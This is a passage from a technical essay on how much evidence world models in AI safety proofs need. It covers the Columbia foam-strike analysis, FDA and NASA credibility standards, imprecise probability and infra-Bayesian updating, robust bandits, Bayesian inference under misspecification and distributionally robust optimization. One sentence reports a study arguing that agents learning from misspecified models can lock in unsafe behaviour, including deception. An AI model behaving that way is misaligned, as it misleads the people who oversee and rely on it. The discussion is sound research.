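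Crater didn't cover the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon panels. The analysts used a similar formula for these panels. Engineers had calibrated it in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one possible trajectory hit the panels at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the analysts judged that it wouldn't penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analysed the panels further.

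On 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, who would report to the mission's leadership. They stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that it was far larger than anything in Crater's database. An hour later McCormack told the leadership that the analysis, done with the "official evaluation tool", showed possible tile damage but no burn-through. He said the foam's size, point of impact and angle were uncertain, but not that Crater had been used outside its tested range. The leadership treated the strike as a maintenance issue, and NASA never obtained the images of the wing that its engineers had asked for. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

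That July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a front-edge panel at 777 feet per second. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the foam made a hole 16 inches across, which surprised the testers.

The fatal damage was to a panel, so the accident doesn't show that Crater was wrong about tiles. The engineers' error was in how they interpreted both formulas. Each formula's result indicated danger, but they dismissed it because they believed the formula overstated the danger, and they hadn't tested that belief on anything like this piece of foam. A model can be conservative for small debris and badly optimistic for large debris, so calling it conservative means little without stating the range of sizes for which that holds.

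### Matching the evidence to the decision

Current standards call for more evidence when more depends on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) explained the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same title.

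A manufacturer first states the question of interest, which has to be about the real world and reasonably narrow. Whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is an acceptable question, but "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then defines the context of use, meaning what the model and other evidence, such as laboratory tests, will each contribute to the answer. Third, it assesses model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.

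The manufacturer then chooses what evidence to collect and how rigorous it should be, given the risk. For a laboratory comparison, the options might range from testing one sample to testing a statistically meaningful number. The manufacturer explains in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, collects it, judges again whether it is enough, and writes a report. The FDA doesn't prescribe how much credibility a given device needs.

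NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which partly responds to the Columbia report, assesses risk more explicitly. It rates the consequences of a wrong decision from negligible to catastrophic, and the model's influence on the decision from negligible to controlling. A model has controlling influence if decision-makers have no other information. If the consequences could include death, a model with even moderate influence is a clear candidate for every requirement in the standard.

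NASA also grades the evidence from 0 to 4. For validation, level 2 requires that the key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system. Level 3 requires data from the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 requires agreement on all outputs over the full operating range in the real environment. These grades don't give a probability that the model is right. According to the original standard, quoted in a NASA (2010) presentation, the scale "does not purport to measure credibility", only the results and the rigour of the process behind them.

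A world model in a safety proof for a new AI system would often fall in the most demanding category, with controlling influence and possibly catastrophic consequences. Level 4 evidence would require data from the system operating in the real world across its full range. Those data won't exist yet if the proof is meant to decide whether to let the system operate in the real world at all.

### Learned simulators

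The FDA's device guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms but excludes standalone machine-learned models. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation applies the same opening steps to AI models, from defining the question of interest to assessing model risk. NASA's handbook for its standard, which NASA (2026) approved in February, applies the same credibility assessment to machine-learned models as to other models when they support critical decisions. A surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation, has all the simulation's assumptions and limitations as well as its own.

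The handbook calls for validation data independent of the training data, and for training data that include abnormal conditions. It warns that a model may learn coincidental patterns, or may fail on noisy real inputs if its training data were too clean. Developers who publish a network's weights often keep the training data private, which can make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate.

Solution verification carries over to surrogates fairly well, because engineers can compare a surrogate with the simulation it approximates. A network trained directly on measurements has no underlying equations, and so no exact solution to approach. Almost all the evidence for trusting it has to come from validation, so the limits of the tested range matter even more.

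### Evidence for a premise

A proof needs a premise such as "whenever the robot brakes, it slows by at least 1 metre per second squared". Validation usually produces something weaker. For example, the area metric is a kind of average, so if a simulation is right about 99 percent of a temperature distribution and off by 100 K on the remaining 1 percent, the metric is only 1 K. A proof that has to cover every run needs a bound on the largest error.

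A modest claim held with 95 percent confidence is also far too weak for long runs. Engineers would need about 170 million steps without an error, or roughly 100 days of continuous driving, to show by testing alone, at 95 percent confidence, that the warehouse robot's model stays within the eight-hour limit of 1 error in 57 million steps. Even that assumes each step is an independent sample of future conditions, which isn't true of steps taken on the same floor.

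Validation is more useful to a proof when engineers validate one cautious bound instead of a whole simulation. They can test the robot's brakes on every surface in the building, take the worst result and subtract a margin. They can also write the tested range into the theorem as a condition. A theorem limited to debris of up to 3 cubic inches would plainly not have applied to Columbia's foam, and people would have been less likely to forget the limit between meetings. But the condition can include only factors that someone thought of. If the engineers vary the robot's speed and load but always test on clean floors, they may not mention oil when they write down the tested range.

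## How can a model express uncertainty that has no known probabilities?

Many premises of a safety proof depend on quantities that can be given only as intervals, like the radius of Roy and Oberkampf's wind tunnel. Tests may show that a brake slips on between 1 and 3 percent of wet days, but not the exact rate or whether it changes from week to week. When nobody has grounds to assign probabilities, economists call the uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. A world model can represent it with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

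### What a single prior adds

An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one marble drawn at random. The example goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares four bets, each of which pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
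|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but nobody who maximizes expected winnings under a single distribution can have both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > b, while preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

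Some experiments find the pattern less often than textbooks suggest, and some economists think it arises because people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. But the point about evidence doesn't depend on what people choose. Someone who has to name one distribution will probably split the 60 marbles evenly and give blue a probability of 1/3, the same as red, even though only the figure for red comes from a count.

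The added number can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose a robot has two brakes, and each fails on 1 trip in 100. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the probability that both fail on the same trip could be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. Using a single distribution means choosing one value from that range. Assuming independence gives 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low if the brakes always fail together, for example because the same oil disables both.

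### Credal sets and the worst case

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave credal sets their name, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around these sets of distributions. For the urn, the credal set K contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. For any quantity f, such as a player's winnings, the lower and upper expectations are

lower(f) = min E_p[f] and upper(f) = max E_p[f],

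where p ranges over K. The maximin rule chooses the action with the largest lower expectation. It picks bet I over II, because 1/3 is more than 0, and bet IV over III, because 2/3 is more than 1/3. These are Ellsberg's preferences.

A credal set has to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that this requirement makes no difference under the maximin rule. The expected value under a mixture is an average of the expected values under its parts, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum.

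*Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) uses a medical example to show where such a set might come from. A cheap blood test on eight people finds one with group AB, two with group O, and five with either A or B. Two treatments work with different probabilities in each group.

| | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

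If we take the sample's frequencies as the population's, treatment 1 does worst when all five people have group A. Its average effectiveness is then (5 × 0.5 + 0.7 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.425, compared with 0.4875 when all five have group B, which is its best case. Treatment 2 has the same limits with the groups reversed, so the maximin rule ranks the two equally. Tossing a fair coin for each patient has a better worst case than either treatment. It averages about 0.456 whatever the mix of A and B, because one treatment gains exactly what the other loses. Randomizing can therefore beat the best fixed choice under a credal set, which it never does under a single distribution.

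A probabilistic model is a credal set with one member, and a nondeterministic model corresponds to the set of all distributions over the listed next states. A modeller can choose a set between these extremes, narrowing it as far as the data support. If the true distribution belongs to the set, a proof can use the lower expectation as a bound without knowing which member is true.

### Two arms with unknown success rates

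*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies the maximin rule to a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.7], and arm 2 with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.8]. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism sets both probabilities anew at every step.

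The lower expectations of arms 1 and 2 are 0.3 and 0.4, so a maximin agent always pulls arm 2 and gets at least 0.4 per round on average. A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as the intervals. If its prior is concentrated on success rates of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, it pulls arm 1, whose actual rate may be as low as 0.3. If arm 2's actual rate is 0.8, the agent loses 0.5 per round compared with the better arm, whereas the maximin agent never loses more than 0.3. However, Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the intervals also pulls arm 2. The example therefore shows only that an arbitrary prior can lead to a bad choice.

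The maximin agent stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 has produced more reward for a thousand rounds, because the mechanism could lower arm 1's rate as soon as the agent switches. This is sensible against an opponent, but if the rates are fixed and unknown, the agent makes no use of what it could have learned about them.

### How new evidence can overturn a good plan

The standard way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and drop any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. An agent that does this and chooses plans by the maximin rule can abandon its best plan when nothing surprising has happened.

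Suppose the player at Ellsberg's urn will hear whether the marble is yellow before betting. If it is yellow, the player wins 1 outright; otherwise, the player has to bet on red or blue. Planning to bet on blue amounts to bet IV, which is worth at least 2/3, and planning to bet on red amounts to bet III, which is worth at least 1/3. The player therefore plans to bet on blue.

The player then hears that the marble isn't yellow. If the original probability of blue was β, the new probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + β). As β rises from 0 to 2/3, this falls from 1 to 1/3, while the new probability of blue rises from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the player switches to red. A player who expects this switch starts with a lower expectation of 1/3 instead of 2/3, and would do better to refuse the information.

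A decision procedure is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best after each observation. Consistency fails here because the worst case has changed. Before the announcement, an urn without blue marbles did not make the plan worse, because it would have held 60 yellow marbles, which also pay. Conditioning on the announcement removes the yellow outcomes, so their payoff no longer makes up for the missing blue marbles.

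An agent's beliefs can also become vaguer whichever result it observes, which philosophers call dilation. For example, someone takes a statement about which you know nothing and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They also hide the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 1/2. If the coin lands with the statement up, it has landed heads exactly if the statement is true, so your probability for heads spreads to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands up.

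Philosophers have proposed other update rules, such as Alpha Cut, which drops the distributions that fit the evidence poorly. *Ambiguity Coherence and Performance* (2025) finds that Alpha Cut also has problems, including with coherence.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the worst-case rule but changes what gets updated. Its motive, according to Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, is that an AI agent often can't include the true environment among the possibilities it starts with. Instead of plain distributions, a hypothesis contains scaled measures with offsets, written

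a = (λμ, b), with a(f) = λ·E_μ[f] + b.

Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ ≥ 0 is its scale, b ≥ 0 is the offset, and f is a plan's return in each history. The plan's value is the smallest a(f) in the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

After an observation, each measure changes according to

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ·E_μ[(1 − L)·g]),

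where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the return in the histories that the observation has ruled out. The new measure keeps only the part of μ that fits. The offset grows by the expected return of the part that doesn't, so the value of the lost branch stays in the calculation.

In the urn example, the observation is "not yellow", and g is 1 because yellow would have paid 1. The update is linear, so we only need to track the extreme members of the set, which are the urn with no blue marbles and the urn with 60.

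| After hearing "not yellow" | No blue marbles | 60 blue marbles | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Weight on blue | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Offset from yellow | 2/3 | 0 | |
| Value of betting on red | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value of betting on blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The player still bets on blue, and the two values are the same as before the announcement. A last step shifts and rescales the set so that a constant return of 0 has value 0 and a constant return of 1 has value 1, which is already true here. With only one measure in the set, the offset would be the same for both bets, so it couldn't affect the choice, and the rule would reduce to ordinary Bayesian updating.

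The drawback of consistency is that the offset depends on g. The player's beliefs after the announcement therefore depend on what a yellow marble would have paid. If it would have paid nothing, both offsets are 0 and the player bets on red, which was also the best plan in that game. This dependence fits poorly with the framework of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, which keeps the world model separate from the specification. An engineer who changed the specification halfway through a run would have to go back to the original set and repeat every update.

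Ranking whole plans also resolves a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga. An agent is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second, offered immediately after, wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Judged separately, each bet has a lower expectation of −10, so a maximin agent refuses both and misses a certain gain of 5. An agent that compares plans covering both bets accepts both. Elga argued that any decision rule for imprecise probabilities must allow an agent to refuse both bets, but later acknowledged that some rules forbid it.

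### Learning part of the world

An agent that begins with no information can't learn by updating each distribution in its set. If its probability for a hypothesis starts as the whole interval from 0 to 1, it stays that way after any evidence that is possible under both the hypothesis and its alternative. To learn, the agent needs hypotheses that hold something fixed.

Kosoy gives the example of a town with three roads. One runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day a controller sets the traffic lights to reduce waiting. The residents make a constant average number of leisure trips, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A hypothesis in this model specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but not the split between beach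 and cinema. The controller can learn the two averages even if it can never predict the split.

Robust bandits, which Kosoy originally called imprecise bandits, turn this into a game of T rounds. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x, and one hypothesis, h*, is true. In each round:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from h*(x).
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

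The guaranteed value of an arm is v(x) = min E_P[r(x, y)], with P ranging over h*(x), and V* is the largest guaranteed value of any arm. The learner's regret is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward].

This regret compares the learner with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If V* is 0.4 per round and the learner earns 3,900 over 10,000 rounds, its regret is 4,000 − 3,900 = 100. This standard is modest, since a different arm might have earned far more against the adversary's actual choices.

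Kosoy proved that for a broad class of linear problems, including the traffic lights, an algorithm can keep regret over T rounds to roughly √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. In the long run, then, the learner's average reward is at least about V*.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) reduced the regret bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters from quadratic to linear and extended the theory to tasks with several steps. They also note that several hypotheses can be true at once. The learner isn't limited to the most pessimistic of these. If an arm's average reward is always at least 0.6, then "at least 0.4" is also true, but a learner with low regret against every hypothesis will still get about 0.6.

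### What a computer can solve

These bounds count rounds, not computing time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which a learner achieves regret of about √T in polynomial time, and no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. In their case, arms x and outcomes y are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of equations

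C·y + B·x + d = 0

that the average outcome has to satisfy. A fixed total of beach and cinema trips is an equation of this kind. A further condition prevents the solutions of these equations from only just grazing the ball of outcomes.

The learner keeps a running estimate of which combinations of arm and average outcome are possible. It plays the arm that looks best under that estimate until the observed averages stray too far from what the estimate allows, then enlarges the estimate. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

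Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the equations include products of three quantities instead of two. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy.

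NP-hardness is less of a problem for verification than for planning. In the generalizations above, searching over all arms is hard, but computing the guaranteed value of one given arm is easy, because it only requires minimizing a linear reward over a convex set. A verifier that checks a single proposed controller doesn't need to search. NP-hardness also concerns the worst instances, so a particular traffic model may be easy.

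### An experiment with traps

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a bandit problem with traps. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, each pull of the better arm also carries a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull, which would make the average reward from the trapped arm 9.6 lower per pull than from the other arm.

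The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table have priors for both, and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
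| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. It has this advantage only when the wrong prior is very wrong. On the figures above, an agent that knew which arm was which would avoid the trapped one once it gave the risky world a probability above 4 percent, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian that started at 50 percent should therefore behave much like the infra-Bayesian agent, though Aryal and colleagues didn't test this.

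In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up 0.4 per round by playing the worse arm almost every time. It can't discover its mistake, because the worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds. Its caution prevented every catastrophe. But a penalty of 1,000 in 1.5 percent of runs averages about 15 per run, less than the 39.6 the agent gives up by playing the worse arm. Its choice makes sense here only if nobody trusts the 1 percent figure, or if a catastrophe deserves a penalty above 1,000.

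The test problems had two arms, few hypotheses and no state that carried over between rounds. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states and large hypothesis classes to future work.

### Choosing the set and trusting it

Someone has to choose the credal set, and evidence rarely determines its exact boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mocks the demand for a single degree of belief by asking why it should be 0.75 and not 0.75001, and the same question applies to the ends of an interval. In the two-armed example, raising arm 1's lower limit from 0.3 to 0.41 reverses the decision. Still, a lower limit is often easier to defend than a full distribution, because setting it too low weakens the guarantee without making it false.

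The maximin rule also ignores everything in the set except the worst case. It ranks an arm with a success rate in [0.40, 0.41] above one with a rate in [0.39, 0.99], though few people who only wanted a high score would choose the first arm. A theorem derives the rule from natural axioms about preferences, but critics can reject the axioms, and philosophers haven't settled on one decision rule for credal sets. The rule is easier to justify in a safety proof, because the purpose of the proof is to establish a lower bound. An agent could use the worst case to decide which actions are permissible and then choose among them on other grounds.

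Bayesian guarantees usually need realizability, meaning that one candidate model is exactly true, but no agent can hold an exact model of a world that contains the agent itself. Kosoy replies that a hypothesis may be a true but coarse description. Kosoy and Pathak build this into their definition, in which a hypothesis specifies the environment only partly and allows any environment that fits the specification, so the traffic controller needs no model of why people prefer the cinema. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, similarly describes how merging states in a model with many states lets an agent ignore the detailed dynamics and still have guarantees for the full process.

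This approach adds probabilities to a sound over-approximation, and its guarantee likewise depends on the model including what actually happens. Appel and Kosoy describe this realizability assumption as much weaker in their framework, but they don't remove it. If a heatwave doubles the number of leisure trips, the total is no longer constant, so the controller's hypotheses are all false and the regret bound no longer applies. A hypothesis that allows any traffic at all would certainly be true, but it would guarantee only what the lights achieve in the worst possible traffic.

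## What goes wrong in statistical inference when every candidate model is false?

Statisticians call a set of candidate models misspecified when all of them are false, as the traffic controller's hypotheses are in a heatwave. Bayesian updating doesn't detect this because it only compares the candidates with each other, so the least bad one can end up with nearly all the probability.

### The winner among false models

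Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the only candidate models are that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.7. A typical run of 100 tosses has 50 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the odds start out equal, they end at

(3.5 × 0.375)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000 to 1.

After 1,000 typical tosses of a fair coin, the odds favor the 0.7 model by about 10⁵⁹ to 1, even though it is as wrong as it was at the start. Bayes' rule doesn't include a direct check of whether the model fits the data. Such a check would expose the error, because a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads lands heads 50 times or fewer in 100 tosses in only about 1 run in 45,000.

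The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model q is from the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)).

For the fair coin, this measure is 0.087 for the 0.7 model and 0.223 for the 0.2 model. An average toss therefore adds the difference, 0.136, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the 0.7 model, so 100 average tosses multiply those odds by about 800,000. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to study what happens as data accumulate when every candidate is false. In 1966 he proved that if one candidate is closest to the truth by this measure, the posterior converges on it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows that the general result needs stronger assumptions than it would if one of the candidates were true.

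The posterior can become confident even when no candidate is closest to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin with candidate biases of 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally wrong. If 53 of 100 tosses land heads, the odds favour 0.8 by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, and if 47 do, they favour 0.2 by the same amount. About 62 percent of 100-toss runs give odds at least this strong for one candidate or the other.

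A false model can also give an accurate estimate with too narrow an interval around it. Suppose a model assumes that measurements of a shelf have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, when it is really 3. After 100 measurements, the model's 95 percent interval is the average plus or minus 0.2 centimetres, which contains the true length only about 49 percent of the time. After 10,000 measurements, the interval is ten times narrower, but its coverage is still 49 percent. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

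### Why the closest model may not be safe

Suppose a robot's brakes slip on 1 trip in 1,000, and the first person it meets is equally likely to pass on the left or the right. Neither candidate model is entirely true.

| | Chance that the brakes slip | Chance that the person passes on the left | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| Model A | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.0036 |
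| Model B | 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 0.0050 |

After 10,000 typical trips, the odds favour model A by about 1.3 million to 1, even though the brakes have slipped ten times and A predicted 0.1 slips. Each slip counts heavily against A, but slips are rare, while B's small, harmless error counts against it on every trip. Divergence weights each error by how often it matters for prediction, regardless of how much damage it does.

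An engineer who needs a bound on slips should therefore test the predictions about slips separately. That works here because there were ten slips to test them on.

An agent that plans with the model that inference selects can act rationally given that model and still cause harm. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies economists' theory of misspecified learning to such agents and argues that unsafe behaviour, including deception, can become locked in regardless of how large the rewards are.

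### When standard Bayes misses the best candidate

The posterior concentrated on the closest candidate in the examples that had one, but Grünwald and van Ommen constructed regression problems in which it fails to do so at ordinary sample sizes.

In one example, the true relationship between X and Y is a flat line at zero. About half of the data points are scattered around this line by random noise, and the rest lie exactly at the origin. The candidates are polynomials of degree up to 50, and all assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line is the closest candidate and also predicts best, but given 100 points, standard Bayes fits a curve that bends to follow the noise. Standard Bayes does very well when trained only on the noisy points, so the harm comes from adding points that lie exactly on the true line.

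This happens because the posterior predicts with a mixture of candidates. If many curves agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere, their mixture gives a narrow distribution for Y near the origin and a wide one elsewhere. The real data have this pattern, but no single candidate does. The mixture therefore assigns high probability to the data, even though its mean predicts Y poorly.

In the main experiment, with 50 possible inputs of which only four matter, the expected squared error was about three times the best achievable until there were about 100 data points. The posterior also implied better accuracy than it had. With 100 possible inputs, recovery took more data. Cross-validation and two other standard methods for choosing a model, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems with these data.

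Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. Their SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values and scores how well individual models drawn from each posterior predict the next data point, so a mixture does not score higher for fitting better than its members. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes selected a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the main experiment with a correct model, it was only slightly worse than standard Bayes. They call their test problem "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

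### Giving the data less weight

Lowering the learning rate to 1/9 makes the interval for the shelf's length three times wider, so it contains the true length 95 percent of the time. But choosing 1/9 requires knowing that the real errors are three times larger than assumed. For the coin with candidates 0.2 and 0.7, a rate of 0.1 makes the odds after 100 tosses about 4 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1. After 1,000 tosses, the odds are back at 800,000 to 1 in favour of a false model.

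Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter. Statisticians have proposed many ways of setting the rate from data, but *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison in which none resolved severe misspecification in all cases.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the model generated ideal data, rather than the observed data itself, and that the observed data lie within some distance R of the ideal data. The user chooses the distance measure and how large R may be. If the distance is relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) and R follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is close to using a learning rate of α/(α + n) for n data points, so the data never count for more than α observations. With α = 20, the odds in the coin example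 level off at about 15 to 1, however many tosses there are. The method suits very large samples, where small flaws in a model would otherwise produce great confidence. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses it to sort blood cells into types, because real clusters of cells don't quite have the shapes that the model assumes.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with any loss function ℓ that measures how badly a candidate θ does on the data. With a weight w on the loss, the generalized posterior is

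posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp(−w·ℓ(θ, data)).

Setting w = 1 and ℓ to the negative logarithm of the likelihood gives Bayes' rule again. The user chooses both ℓ and w. The engineer with the slipping brakes could choose a loss that scores only predictions about slips, and model B would then win overwhelmingly. But doubling w squares the odds without changing which candidate wins. Jewson points out that the framework doesn't guarantee that the resulting confidence means anything until someone calibrates w.

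These methods still let the posterior settle on one candidate if w is fixed. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) instead looks for the mixture of candidates that predicts best and keeps it as data accumulate. In the coin example, this mixture gives 60 percent to 0.7 and 40 percent to 0.2, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) uses the difference between this posterior and the standard one to detect misspecification. In a seismic example, the two posteriors were almost identical when the model had the sensor locations right. When it had them wrong, the two differed clearly, and the standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors.

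*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) also favours a prediction-oriented method, after finding that generalized posteriors don't solve every problem. For safety proofs, though, it matters which predictions the mixture gets right. The 60/40 mixture gives the correct probability for a single toss, but if the unknown bias stays fixed across tosses, it gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 4 percent, when the true figure is 0.1 percent.

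### Planning for every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization doesn't try to find the right distribution. It chooses the decision x that does best against the worst distribution near the data:

minimize over x: max E_P[loss(x, ξ)], over all P with W(P, P̂) ≤ ε.

Here ξ is the uncertain quantity, P̂ is the distribution of the observed data, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distributions within radius ε of P̂ form a Wasserstein ball.

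Suppose a robot takes 0.5 metres to stop in each of 100 tests on a dry floor, and oil would double this distance. The distribution of stopping distances would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 metres from the test data if 1 percent of stops were on oil, and 0.5 metres away if all of them were. A ball of radius 0.02 metres around the test data therefore covers an occasional patch of oil but not a fully oily floor. If the robot brakes 0.7 metres from a wall, the worst distribution in the ball lengthens 10 percent of stops by 0.2 metres, which is enough to reach the wall. To reduce that share to 1 percent, the robot would have to brake 2.5 metres from the wall.

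Statistical theory offers ways to choose the radius. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric* (2017), a study of power grids, gives the formula

ε = D·√((2/N)·ln(1/(1 − β))),

where D is the largest possible difference between outcomes, N the number of observations and β the desired confidence. If stopping distances can differ by up to 1 metre, 100 tests and 95 percent confidence give a radius of 0.24 metres. The study found such values overly conservative. Engineers can also tune the radius on held-out data, or treat it as a dial between robustness and cost, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes.

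However, the formula covers only sampling error. After a million tests on the dry floor, it gives a radius of 0.0024 metres, but the oily floor is still 0.5 metres away. Tuning the radius on held-out data has the same limitation if those data also come from the dry floor. To cover a change nobody has observed, the radius has to be based on knowledge of how oil affects braking, or on a guess.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses trained models to set both the centre and the radius of the Wasserstein ball. In tests that included shifted distributions and real financial data, this could improve reliability, but it didn't automatically produce smaller radii or better decisions.

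A misspecified model at the centre makes matters worse, because the ball must be larger to include the truth. A ball centred on a coin with a bias of 0.7 must extend 0.2 in each direction to include the fair coin, so it also includes a bias of 0.9. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) centres the ball on a prediction designed to withstand misspecification, and measures distance differently. Its method beat other Bayesian and data-based versions on inventory and investment problems.

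Deriving the set from the posterior alone does not help either. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026), such sets shrink as the posterior concentrates, so the decision model needs a separate allowance for misspecification, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### A bound on the probability of harm

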